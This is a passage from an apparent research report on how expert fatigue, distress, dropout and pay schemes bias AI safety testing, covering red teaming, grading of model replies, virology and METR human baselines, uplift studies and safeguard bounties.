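The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose that people at first miss 7% of targets and raise false alarms on 7% of empty displays. Their sensitivity is about 2.95 and their criterion is 0. If they become more reluctant to say "yes" but can still tell targets from empty displays as well as before, their criterion rises and their sensitivity stays the same. At a criterion of 0.95, they will miss 30% of targets and raise false alarms on less than 1% of empty displays.

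Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the criterion shifted by 1.8 standard deviations on average, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The true shift may be smaller, since small studies reported the largest effects. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* likewise cites evidence of the effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners. Miss rates have reached 30% among radiologists and 95% among screeners, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, although rarity may not account for all of those misses.

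Lapses of attention may explain much of the effect. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who had searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The target appeared in 10% of displays for some participants and 50% for others. After a quarter of the displays, the program asked whether they had been thinking about something else. In most analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the difference between the groups. People may therefore miss rare targets partly because they are bored, although the study relied on participants to report their own mind wandering.

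The closest match in model testing is the expert who reads through hundreds of replies, nearly all harmless, to mark the dangerous ones. If 18 replies were violations, a reader who missed 30% of them would overlook about five, while one who missed 7% would overlook about one. No study here tested such readers, and there is good reason to doubt that the effect would take the same form, because it was larger when people learned after every display whether they had been right, and graders of model replies seldom get such prompt feedback. Caruso and colleagues note that in some classification tasks without feedback, people did the opposite and began to count milder cases as targets once clear ones became rare. A biologist who sees no dangerous recipes for weeks might start to mark ordinary textbook advice as dangerous.

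Active attackers differ more from airport screeners, because they make their own opportunities and will often recognise a success at once. But if successes are rare, that probably affects how long they keep trying. One leading account of visual search includes a quitting threshold, the point at which a person gives up on a display and declares it empty. Similarly, a red teamer who has failed fifty times could make a few halfhearted attempts and decide that the model is safe. Kim and colleagues' participants struggled at first but improved markedly after their first success. However, they succeeded in 52 of 82 attacks, and nobody knows how long their enthusiasm would have lasted if only one attack in a hundred had worked.

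### Distress from harmful material

*When Testing AI Tests Us* argues that red teaming can harm testers' mental health in a way that viewing harmful material does not. A red teamer pretends to be a malicious person, imagines what harm that person could do, coaxes the model into helping, writes up the result and starts again. The paper calls this interactional labour. Because red teamers help create the material, they may feel guilty about it, even though they know they are talking to a machine. The paper warns that they may suffer moral injury, the lasting guilt or shame that can follow when people do, witness or fail to prevent something that violates their deepest beliefs.

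Much of the paper's case rests on analogies with actors who play disturbing roles, therapists who hear about abuse, photographers who document wars, moderators who review violent posts, soldiers who have killed, and slaughterhouse workers. These suggest plausible dangers but can't show how common the harm is among red teamers, since a moderator may see thousands of graphic images a day and a soldier has harmed a real person. The best link to AI is an experiment in which people gave electric shocks to a virtual character. They showed signs of stress even though they knew the character wasn't real, but less so when it communicated only by text, as most models do.

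There is little direct empirical research on the subject, as *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) acknowledges. In the main study, *AURA* (2024), Zhang, Amores and colleagues surveyed 67 people and interviewed 22 in the summer of 2023. Only 9 of those surveyed did any red teaming, and 5 of the 9 also moderated or labelled content, so the effects of the different jobs are hard to separate. Jina Suh of Microsoft Research is an author of both *AURA* and *When Testing AI Tests Us*, so the two papers are not fully independent.

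Zhang and colleagues found people who were suffering. One had to study white supremacist blogs to learn how their writers talked. Red teamers could feel worse about themselves as they got better at producing harmful output. Across the survey, people who spent more hours with harmful content slept worse. But average sleep quality was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare. *When Testing AI Tests Us* lists both among the symptoms that red teamers report, but it also acknowledges that red teamers in an earlier Anthropic study felt positive about their work.

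Kim and colleagues measured 20 people before and after an attack session, which gives firmer evidence of change, although they had no comparison group. Distress rose by about one standard deviation, a large effect. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma against their group, while their positive mood and individual self-esteem held steady. Five reacted badly enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support. They had already turned away seven applicants with signs of trauma, so an unscreened group might have fared worse.

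Most of these participants nevertheless wanted to continue, so a tester can be upset and still engaged. Effort may suffer later, when the tester dreads the next session or stops reacting. One of Zhang and colleagues' interviewees said that becoming hardened to harmful content could cloud a person's judgement. A numb grader might rate a dangerous reply as routine. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), by Microsoft's red team, says that testers need to be able to disengage from disturbing work.

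These studies concern hate speech, abuse and prejudice, so how well they apply to a specialist depends on what that person tests. A biologist who asks about growing viruses will rarely see anything gruesome. More likely burdens are fear of what the answers make possible and secrecy, which prevents the biologist from talking it over with friends. David Relman's reaction to the chatbot he tested fits this description. So does a September 2026 report in the Korean newspaper ETNews, citing the Financial Times, of anxiety and burnout among people who study AI's dangers. According to the report, several staff at the UK's AI Security Institute struggled with their mental health. Neglect by managers can add to the strain.

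Security testers are used to thinking like attackers, and most malicious code is not upsetting to read, so boredom and long runs of failure probably wear them down more than distress does. That could change if the job includes writing extortion messages or scams aimed at vulnerable people.

How testing affects a lawyer depends mostly on the subject. Contract questions are likely to cause little more than fatigue, but cases of child abuse or domestic violence could affect a lawyer much as they affect a moderator. Lawyers who test for prejudice against their own group may suffer the effects that Kim and colleagues measured. Boru Gollo was the only African on OpenAI's GPT-4 team, and when a team has only one member from a group, nobody else from that group can share this testing.

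## How does reduced effort damage safety data, and how can it be detected?

Experts who have stopped trying still hand in reports, grades and answers, so the damage rarely shows up as missing data. It can bias a safety judgement in either direction. A red teamer who has lost interest finds fewer flaws, so the model looks safer than it is. If biologists guess their way through a human baseline test, they lower the score the model has to beat, and it looks more capable than it is. A developer relying on both results might wrongly conclude that its model knows more virology than virologists do and that its safeguards hold.

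### Grading and uplift studies

Careless grading can narrow the measured gap between two models and sometimes inflate both their scores. Suppose one model answers 80% of a test correctly and another 40%. If a tired grader decides one answer in five by tossing a coin, the recorded scores are about 74% and 42%, and the gap shrinks from 40 points to 32. If the grader instead passes those answers because they read well, the gap shrinks by the same amount, but the scores rise to 84% and 52%. Tired graders may well let fluent answers through. The Bing judges' scores rose gradually over a session, and some users of Mythos 5.1 reused its guessed yield figures without challenging them.

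Graders who give a model undeserved credit for laboratory advice make it look more dangerous than it is. But if their job is to spot harmful replies, approving every reply makes the model look safer.

When participants drop out of an uplift study, the error depends on who leaves. In a hypothetical study, 20 people work with an AI model and score 60% on average, and 20 work without it. If everyone stayed, ten of those without it would score 60% and ten would score 20%, an average of 40%, so the true uplift is 20 points. If five of the weaker ones get frustrated and quit, the average of those who remain rises to 47% and the measured uplift falls to 13 points. If five of the stronger ones leave for better-paid work instead, the average falls to 33% and the measured uplift rises to 27 points.

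One protection against bias from dropout is to have each person work both with and without AI. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) had ten people from fields such as English and philosophy alternate over two months between tasks with AI models and tasks with only the internet. When someone in such a group leaves, both sides of the comparison lose the same person. Another 47 people, with scientific or technical backgrounds, typically did one task each under a single condition, so their results lacked that protection. Overall, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). However, everyone knew whether they had AI, and people without it may not try as hard, which would exaggerate the uplift even if nobody quit.

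Participants can also stay in a study but withhold some of their tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) leaves out a study of 57 software developers by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR had warned that the developers were selective about which tasks they submitted and unreliable in reporting their time. For example, if developers held back tasks they would have hated to do without AI, the study would have missed the tasks on which AI helps most.

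A fixed task removes that choice. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had eight hours of active work to speed up the same model fine-tuning script. The researchers randomly gave each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Participants with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match the eight-hour result with Opus 4.6, which made them 1.8 times as fast. But participants could still choose how hard to work. If the Opus 4.6 group had put in less effort during the last few hours, their final result would have been worse, and the Fable 5 group would have needed less time to match it.

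### The chance of missing a flaw

Suppose that an attentive red teamer finds a particular flaw at a rate of 0.05 per hour, or once in 20 hours on average. If the rate stays constant, the chance of still not having found the flaw after *t* hours is:

P(missed) = e^(−0.05*t*)

If an expert discovers a flaw at a rate of 0.05 per hour, the chance of missing it after 60 hours is e^(−3), or about 5%. If the expert's effort and discovery rate both halve after hour 20, that chance rises to e^(−(20 × 0.05 + 40 × 0.025)) = e^(−2), or about 14%. The time sheet would record 60 hours in both cases. Getting back to 5% would take the tired expert another 40 hours at half effort, or a fresh colleague with the same skills 20 hours.

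The constant rate is a strong assumption, because it makes the sixtieth hour as likely to turn up the flaw as the first. Real experts may try their best ideas early and then run short, or may get better as they learn how the model behaves. Some flaws are also harder to find than others. If half of them have a discovery rate of 0.09 per hour and the other half 0.01, the average is still 0.05, but 60 attentive hours will miss about 28% of them. The tired expert, whose time is equivalent to 40 attentive hours, will miss about 35%. If an attack depends on a technique that the expert doesn't know, the rate is zero and extra hours won't help.

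The same reasoning applies to the number of expert hours needed to break a safeguard, an obvious measure of its robustness. Suppose five experts attack a safeguard. One breaks it after 10 hours, another after 20, and the other three give up after 30 hours each. The successful attacks took 15 hours on average, but that figure makes the safeguard look weaker than it is because it ignores the experts who failed. If breaks occur at a constant rate, the right estimate is the total hours worked divided by the number of breaks, which is 120 / 2 = 60 hours per break. But if the three who failed made no real effort in the second half of their time, only 75 of the hours were attentive and the estimate drops to 37.5, so counting the idle hours makes the safeguard look stronger than it is.

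If nobody breaks the safeguard in *T* attentive hours, the result only rules out break rates above roughly 3/*T* per hour, at 95% confidence. Sixty attentive hours without a success are therefore still compatible with a safeguard that takes an expert 20 hours to break on average. If only 40 of those hours were attentive, the average could be as low as about 13 hours. A determined attacker may also keep trying long after a contractor has lost interest.

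### How virologists came to score 22.1%

Human baselines raise the same doubt about effort. The baseline for the Virology Capabilities Test has supported some striking claims about AI. The test's developers recruited virologists with at least one year of graduate-level research experience and an average of just under six. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, many became interested after talking to staff at the American Society of Virology's annual meeting, because it was hard to explain enough in a cold email. Sixty-eight experts submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. Other experts reviewed and edited each question in a double-blind process, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. That left 322 questions, 221 of which included an image.

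For the baseline, each virologist answered questions in areas they had named as their specialties. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) adds that the virologists had not helped write or review those questions. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question, as Zhang, Knight and colleagues report, and could use any resource except language models and colleagues. They averaged 22.1%. SecureBio's account does not state what it paid them or whether any of them dropped out partway, so outsiders cannot easily judge how much reason they had to try hard.

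The scoring makes this more important. Each question lists four to ten statements, and an answer counts only if it identifies every correct one. If an expert has an independent 80% chance of judging each of six statements correctly, the chance of getting the whole question right is 0.8⁶, or 26%. If a little carelessness lowers the accuracy on each statement to 75%, that chance falls by almost a third, to 18%.

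OpenAI's o3, the best model in SecureBio's original comparison, would probably have outscored the virologists even if they had all answered carefully. It scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 94% of the virologists on the questions that each had answered. If a share *g* of the experts' answers were blind guesses that earned nothing, their score on the remaining answers would have been 22.1% / (1 − *g*). For that to reach 43.8%, *g* would have to be about 50%, which is hard to believe of practising virologists. Closer results are less certain. According to AI Frontiers, GPT-4o beat 53% of the experts, so a modest amount of guessing could have decided whether it came out above or below the typical virologist.

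SecureBio explains the low score differently. The right answer to each question is the consensus of a few virologists, and individual experts were worse than expected at identifying it. Models are trained on writing from the whole field, so they may better predict what a group of specialists would agree on. This explanation fits the results, but without a measure of effort, the baseline cannot show how much of the shortfall came from specialists' narrow experience and how much from haste.

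As models improve, errors in the expert baseline matter less for judging whether models outperform experts. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores from 48.3% to 61% for 13 models on SecureBio's test about human pathogens, where the median expert scored below 31%. Even the weakest of those models would keep its lead unless more than a third of the experts' answers were empty guesses. But people also use expert baselines to judge what novices can do with AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues found that novices with AI outperformed experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score. Artificially low expert scores would exaggerate the novices' advantage.

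### METR's timed baselines

METR's best-known human baselines measure how long people take, and this can reverse the direction of the error. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed professionals on software tasks and then calculated each model's time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. They fitted a curve of this form:

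P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *t* is the time successful people took, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time. Because the curve depends only on the ratio of *h* to *t*, recording every task as 30% shorter than it is will make every horizon 30% shorter too.

When people give up on a task, the results can make a model look less capable than it is. Kwa and colleagues dropped failed attempts when they calculated a task's length, so if slower people give up, only the faster people's times count. The task then looks shorter than it is, which understates the ability of a model that can do it. In an ordinary comparison of test scores, giving up would lower the human score and make the model look better.

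Tadepalli describes how METR selects and pays these people, whom it calls baseliners. METR recruits them mainly through its staff's professional networks, requires a degree from a top-100 university or more than three years of relevant experience, and sets a qualifying task. They earn $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour for success and speed. On HCAST, a collection of 189 tasks, baseliners succeeded in 61% of attempts, and only 110 tasks had at least one success. For the subset of tasks in their study, Kwa and colleagues counted 286 usable successes from about 460 attempts. A co-author, replying to a critique, put the cost of baselining at more than $150,000.

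Well-paid, well-qualified baseliners failed nearly four times in ten. Some lacked the necessary expertise. Others gave up, perhaps because of an interruption or boredom, and the pay scheme gave baseliners a reason to guess or quit when another task promised more money. Kwa and colleagues left out the failures partly because a model would not fail for such reasons. They also calculated the baseliners' own time horizon, which was about an hour and a half, a figure they regard as artificially low. One might expect about eight hours, since METR was willing to pay for up to that long on a task.

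A less drastic method is to treat someone who quits after three hours as evidence that the task takes more than three hours. METR (2026) accepts, in a note on the limits of its method, that this would lengthen the measured times. ErnestScribbler (2026) took failed attempts into account in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the models' horizons rose by 28% to 47%. This kind of correction may still be too small if it assumes that the quitters would otherwise have taken about as long as those who carried on, because METR's baseliners had most reason to quit when a task was going badly.

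Random error in the human times may have the opposite effect. It weakens the measured relation between a task's length and a model's success, which flattens the fitted curve. For a model that already solves most of the tasks, this can overestimate the task length at which it succeeds half the time. In a separate analysis, METR (2026) estimated that correcting for this could cut the horizons of leading models by about 30%, but could not rule out anything from no cut to 60%. The two corrections may partly cancel out, but they can't be relied on to do so.

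The rate of progress is much more reliable than any one model's horizon, because if all the human times are off by the same proportion, the error cancels when models are compared. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The one bias that could still change it is that METR might have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the available data could not test.

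The choice of people can matter more than their effort. Contractors whom Kwa and colleagues gave some real problems from METR's software took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81, and both did it perfectly. METR therefore advises readers of *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* to think of a two-hour task as one that would take a new hire or freelance contractor two hours.

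METR had to estimate how long a task takes when nobody succeeded at it. *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* describes one such task. The contributor who supplied it hired a playtester to try it, and both earned more if the playtester reported more hours. The contributor trusted the playtester but disliked the incentive, and noticed that METR's data gave 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 for the hard one. However, leaving out all the estimated tasks barely changed the overall trend.

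Estimated task times will probably matter more as models take on longer work. Of the 31 tasks in METR's January 2026 collection that it rated at eight hours or more, only five had measured times, according to Tadepalli. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure. A single human attempt at a 24-hour task takes three working days, during which the person may lose interest, fall ill or leave for a better offer.

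### Ways to catch careless work

To detect reduced effort, a project can include hidden items whose answers it already knows. Suppose a grader approves every fifth answer without reading it, and half of those grades are right. Each hidden item then has a 10% chance of exposing the grader, and ten of them have a 65% chance of exposing the grader at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰). The method works only if a careful expert would almost never get the item wrong. On the Virology Capabilities Test, where specialists missed nearly four questions in five, a wrong answer would reveal very little about effort. Easier items solve that problem, but an expert may recognise them as a check. The known answer can also be wrong. SecureBio found a few cases in which models consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key, and began to ask how to measure progress once expert knowledge is no longer a reliable standard.

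The equivalent for a red team is a planted flaw, but finding a single flaw would hardly distinguish an attentive expert from a tired one. At the discovery rates used above, the attentive expert would find it within 60 hours 95% of the time and the tired expert 86% of the time. A project would need dozens of planted flaws to measure the difference with any confidence, and few models will have that many realistic, independent ones.

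Duplicate grading is easier to arrange, but two people can agree and both be wrong. If two graders mark every reply from a very safe model harmless without reading any, they will agree perfectly but miss the few harmful replies. The kappa statistic that Abdulmumin and colleagues used for the Setswana tweets would be 1. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for how often each grader uses each label, would be undefined because the agreement expected by chance would also be 100%.

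*Annotating the Annotators* (Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2025) shows how little agreement between annotators can reveal in real work. The researchers hired two companies to find 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and oversimplified causes, in internet memes. Two annotators labelled each meme and settled their differences with a third person. The annotators were professionals with at least a bachelor's degree, but the subject specialist was an expert in argumentation, who relabelled 100 of the settled memes each week. The annotators' agreement with one another had no reliable relation to their agreement with the expert.

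Discussion brought the annotators' labels closer to the expert's. Individual annotators' agreement with the expert, measured by Cohen's kappa, ranged from 0.13 to 0.38 over the campaign, compared with 0.46 to 0.61 for the labels they settled on together. The most common remaining error was missing a technique altogether (1,102 times), followed by naming a technique that was absent (706) and confusing one technique with another (193). Missed techniques also persisted across many weeks, whereas wrong labels came in bursts that faded after the expert pointed them out. Bassi and colleagues suspect that overload and wandering attention caused some of the misses. If the same holds for people who read model replies, missed problems, which matter most for safety, will also be the hardest errors to correct.

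Since an expert's time is expensive, Bassi and colleagues propose a model for deciding when to use it. Annotators first label *N* items without supervision and then *M* items that the expert checks. If they get a share *p* of the items wrong, each undetected error costs *c* and each check costs *d*, the expected cost of a round is:

cost = *cNp* + *dM*

The project can also use the errors the expert finds to update its estimate of *p*, then check more work when errors increase and less when they decrease. Ignoring what annotators learn from it, a check is worthwhile when *cp* is greater than *d*. If the loss from overlooking a dangerous reply is a thousand times the expense of checking one, checks are worthwhile at any error rate above 0.1%.

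This model assumes that the expert catches every error and that annotators should make fewer errors as they learn. Fatigue undermines both assumptions. A project that cuts back its checks after a good first month may do so just as its graders begin to tire, so it should keep some random checks until the end and check the reviewer's work as well.

Experts can also disagree for good reasons. The three chemists who disagreed about how much Mythos 5.1 had helped them may have tried different problems or had different ideas of what counts as help. Careful people disagree even about plain facts. In *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), 12 people, from master's students to professors, recorded details from research papers, such as how the researchers had recruited and paid their annotators. Agreement among the 12 was only 0.585 on a scale similar to kappa's.

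Discarding grades that differ from the majority would remove some of the best judgements along with the careless ones. It is better to ask dissenters for their reasons, or to give them the same item a few weeks later without saying it is a repeat. Someone with a considered minority view will usually give the same grade again, while someone who guessed often won't. People could also repeat a grade from memory, so the test works best on items that are easy to forget.

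Time logs catch only extreme cases. An expert who answers a difficult virology question in 40 seconds has probably not thought about it, but the Setswana students sped up most while their agreement was still high. Long times can also mislead, because they can include time not spent on the problem itself. Kwa and colleagues watched 50 recordings of METR's baseliners and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent a quarter to three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit.

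Recordings also help catch people who secretly use AI. METR recorded baseliners' screens and audio, and excluded attempts that involved forbidden AI tools. Zhang, Knight and colleagues could see every request to the models on their own platform but could not rule out that some participants used other models elsewhere. They thought this unlikely because most people doing the written tasks were on-site staff who were paid by the hour and gained nothing from a higher score. Software that looks for signs of AI in writing cannot check answers given by ticking boxes.

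Hidden AI use raises a human baseline when the AI is better than the person, and carelessness lowers it. A panel with both problems could still produce a believable average. In an uplift study, secret AI use by people who are supposed to work without it makes the model's help look smaller.

A project can look for declining effort by giving each expert the questions in a random order. Late questions are then no harder on average than early ones, so a fall in accuracy must come from the expert or the working conditions. Improvement with practice may offset some of the decline. For long tasks, Zhang, Knight and colleagues collected people's best guess, confidence and notes at regular intervals. These records could show that an expert stopped making progress after an hour and left the answer unchanged for the next five.

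### What a report should disclose

Readers can allow for lost effort only if they know how the work was done, and published research often leaves this out. Kunilovskaya and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology, published between 2018 and 2025. Reporting has improved over time, and most papers in the field now go through a responsible research checklist introduced in 2022. Papers often state how they recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they labelled. They often omit training, pay, how far annotators agreed and how disputes were settled, especially when the annotation was used to evaluate a model. The papers came from a keyword search and few concern safety testing, but the findings are relevant because frontier testers also evaluate models.

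The audit's list of 26 items is a reasonable starting point. It covers the task, agreement, workload, recruitment and qualifications, pay, social background and quality control. Kunilovskaya and colleagues score each task by the share of applicable items that the paper reports, so a project with one grader is not penalized for omitting agreement between graders. The STREAM (ChemBio) standard already requires some of this information for human baselines.

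Reports on frontier models should add the details readers need to judge how much effort experts made. They should state how many experts the project invited, how many accepted and whether they had worked for the developer before. They should also give the range of hours individuals worked and the length of the longest sessions, because 300 hours from 30 people is different from 300 hours from three. Each report should list the basic fee, the rules for any bonus, the time limits and the permitted tools. It should also state how many experts started, how many finished, when the others left and which answers the researchers threw out. Uplift studies should give dropout figures separately for each group.

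By these standards, METR is unusually open about the pay, failures and hours in its baselines, which is why outsiders could recalculate its results. The public accounts of the Virology Capabilities Test are clearer about how the questions were made than about the people who answered them. They also differ on the number of contributors. SecureBio counts 68 experts who submitted questions, while AI Frontiers mentions 57 who helped develop the test. Both figures could be right if some experts' questions did not pass review.

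Red-team reports should include the length of each session and how many hours into testing each finding came. If ten experts found flaws only in the first 20 of 60 hours, they may have found all the easy ones or they may have grown tired. A developer can find out which by having a fresh expert test the same model for another 20 hours.

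## How do the amount and form of payment change the work?

A developer that hires a new expert for 20 hours at $150 an hour pays $3,000, whether or not the expert finds anything. The developer could instead pay only for each flaw found. This may cost less, but it shifts the risk of an unsuccessful search to the expert, and many experts will refuse to take that risk. The form of payment therefore affects who does the work as well as how they do it.

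### What experts earn

Most published rates come from advertisements for work on training data. Recruiters offer civil rights attorneys $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Typical offers are lower. The job board AITraining.jobs summarized 3,262 rates advertised on 49 platforms in *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs* (2026). The median was $50 an hour in early December, and the usual range was $35 to $150.

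Pay can depend as much on the platform as on the profession. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* compares the median rates that platforms advertise for jobs open to US residents. On 4 December 2026, the median rate in a category covering law, medicine and finance was $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Part of that gap presumably reflects different work, since the category could include both surgeons and bookkeepers.

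A good hourly rate doesn't guarantee a good income. Katya, the content marketer who trained models for Mercor, saw her first project stop after two days, and a supervisor cancelled it a few days later. She was counting on the money to rent a flat, according to 凤凰网. The advertisement that first led her to Mercor offered at least $45 an hour. At that rate, two eight-hour days pay $720. If she kept 80 hours free over a fortnight and no other work arrived, she would average $9 an hour.

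Mercor then offered her another project, with an induction on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes after she signed. She accepted and worked until she had to sleep. People who fear the work will vanish have good reason to work very long sessions, which are likely to impair their judgement. Earnings also differ enormously between contractors. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in an hour as another contractor did in a week.

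Figures for safety testing are scarcer. Most of the experts who tested GPT-4 earned about $100 an hour, and METR pays the people who set its human baselines $50 to $100 plus bonuses. AITraining.jobs' *Geophysics Expert*, a Mercor listing, offers $80 to $90 an hour for designing and reviewing tests of models on mineral exploration data. This is evaluation work but not safety testing. These rates are no higher than those for training data. A lawyer who can earn $400 an hour training a model would take a large pay cut to test one for $100. However, the GPT-4 figure is more than three years old, and confidential contracts may pay better.

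### Pay by the hour or by the item

With hourly pay, the developer bears the risk that the expert finds nothing. An expert who spends 40 hours failing to break a safeguard earns as much as one who breaks it in the 40th hour, so neither earns more by exaggerating a minor finding. Both are also paid for the time they spend checking a doubtful answer.

But experts on hourly pay don't lose pay by working slowly. If the contract ends when the safeguard breaks, they also have a reason to delay reporting that they broke it. Clients often respond by monitoring the hours, and Mercor had Katya install surveillance software on her computer before she started. Such software can show that an expert was at the keyboard but can't show whether they were thinking about the problem.

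Payment per item rewards experts for finishing tasks. The biologists who provided the baseline for *ABC-Bench* earned a flat fee per completed task, which made the cost predictable for the researchers but left the biologists with the risk that a task would take longer than expected.

Suppose a grader gets $60 per answer and needs 40 minutes to check one properly, which pays $90 an hour. Skimming each answer in 20 minutes would pay $180 an hour. If reviewers refuse to pay for the skimmed answers they reject, skimming still pays more unless they reject at least half. Few projects check thoroughly enough to reject that many. The threat of losing future work is a stronger deterrent, as long as the grader expects more work.

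Payment per item also means that experts earn less for their time on difficult items, so those who can choose will tend to skip them. Reporting a problem may take more work than missing it. For example, a grader who marks a reply as dangerous may have to write an explanation, while approving it takes one click and pays the same.

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of this kind of extra work on 2,784 US crowd workers. Each was paid a flat £1.95 to check ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI system had supposedly extracted from company reports. The researchers had planted errors in some of the figures. Half the workers only had to mark the wrong figures, while the other half also had to enter the correct values. The second group marked fewer figures as wrong. They missed more errors but also rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was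 within about two percentage points of the first group's. Similar accuracy would be less reassuring in safety testing, where missing a dangerous reply usually matters more than flagging a harmless one.

### Bonuses for accuracy

The same experiment tested a bonus. Just before starting, a random half of the workers were told that the most accurate 10% would receive an extra £0.75. Beck and colleagues had registered their hypotheses in advance and measured performance on the last seven of the ten tables. The bonus did not improve accuracy, nor did it have a significant effect in a statistical model that adjusted for workers' age, sex, ethnicity, speed and attitudes to AI.

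The bonus may have been too small. With one winner in ten, it was worth an average of 7.5 pence per person, less than 4% of the basic fee. Working hard enough to double the chance of winning to 20% would add only another 7.5 pence on average. Beck and colleagues suggest another explanation, that people were already doing their best and some of the work was beyond them. Workers caught 82% of the planted errors that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions, and a bonus could not give them that understanding.

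Developers hire domain experts because they have such knowledge, so a well-designed bonus might work better for them than it did for these workers. It might also work less well, since people who earn $200 an hour elsewhere are unlikely to notice a small bonus. Beck and colleagues review earlier studies of crowd work, which had mixed results. Some found that performance pay increased engagement, others found no effect, and higher fixed pay did not consistently produce better labels.

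A token payment could even reduce effort, by making a favour feel like a badly paid job. Beck and colleagues saw no sign of this, but all their workers had come for the money, not to do a favour. The workers' attitudes to AI mattered more than the bonus did. Those who were sceptical of AI caught more of its supposed errors than those who liked it.

An accuracy bonus also requires a known right answer. The emissions tables had one, but there is often none for a biologist's estimate of how much a model would help an attacker. If a project instead rewards agreement with other graders, graders earn the most by guessing what the others will say, and a biologist who reports something the others missed loses money.

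### METR's cut from $150 to $50 an hour

Pay rates can also change which work people are willing to do. METR (2026) describes two studies of whether AI tools speed up experienced open-source programmers. Participants listed tasks from their own projects, and a random draw decided whether they could use AI on each one. METR paid $150 an hour in the first study, which ran from February to June 2025, and $50 an hour in the second, which began in August. Ten people from the first study and 47 new participants provided more than 800 tasks for the second.

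In the first study, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In the second, they took 18% less time for the returning programmers (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (from 15% less to 9% more). Tadepalli left out the new results because METR considers them unreliable. More programmers had become unwilling to do half their work without AI, which made it harder to recruit and keep participants. Between 30% and 50% of the participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one completed none of the tasks randomly assigned to be done without it. The true speedup is therefore likely to be larger.

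One participant admitted to avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. A simple calculation shows how pay could affect such a choice. Let *p* be the hourly pay and *w* the value that the programmer puts on an hour of time. Submitting the task leads to either 2 or 20 paid hours with equal probability, an average of 11, so it is worth 11(*p* − *w*). Keeping the task out of the study means doing it with AI and without pay, which costs 2*w*. Submitting it is the better choice when:

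11(*p* − *w*) > −2*w*, or *w* < 11*p*/9

At $150 an hour, the task is worth submitting only for programmers who value their time at less than about $183 an hour. At $50, that limit falls to about $61. Cutting pay from $150 to $50 would therefore make the task no longer worthwhile for programmers who value their time between those two limits, including many experienced professionals.

METR attributes the problem mainly to programmers' rising expectations of AI, but thinks lower pay probably contributed. Nobody can tell how much, because the AI tools, the projects and most of the participants also changed when the pay rate did. METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay. In an uplift study with biologists or lawyers, a low fee could cause the same problem if it drives away the people who most dislike working without AI. Recruiting more people at the same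 low fee would not correct the bias.

### Bounties and the risk of finding nothing

A bounty pays only for success. Suppose that a serious attempt on a safeguard takes 40 hours and that the expert could earn $150 an hour elsewhere. Hourly pay for the attempt would be $6,000. If the bounty is $25,000 and the chance of success is 2%, the attempt is worth only $500 on average. The two arrangements break even when:

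chance of success = (hours × hourly rate) / bounty = 6,000 / 25,000 = 24%

Doubling the bounty to $50,000 halves the break-even chance to 12%, but a 2% chance is then worth only $1,000. The bounty would have to be $300,000 for a 2% chance to match the hourly pay.

Actual bounties are much closer to the lower figures. OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first complete success against its biological and chemical safeguards by a single general method, and $10,000 to the first team to succeed with several methods. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) again offered $25,000 for the first complete success. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised the reward to $50,000 and made the bounty an ongoing private program. OpenAI may also give smaller awards for partial success at its discretion, so an expert can't count on one.

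Paying only the first person to succeed makes the bounty worth much less to each expert. Suppose ten equally skilled experts each have a 24% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.76¹⁰, or 94%, so each has a 9.4% chance of being first. The $25,000 bounty is then worth about $2,340 to each expert, in return for time worth $6,000. The developer gets up to 400 hours of work for no more than $25,000, while paying by the hour could have cost $60,000.

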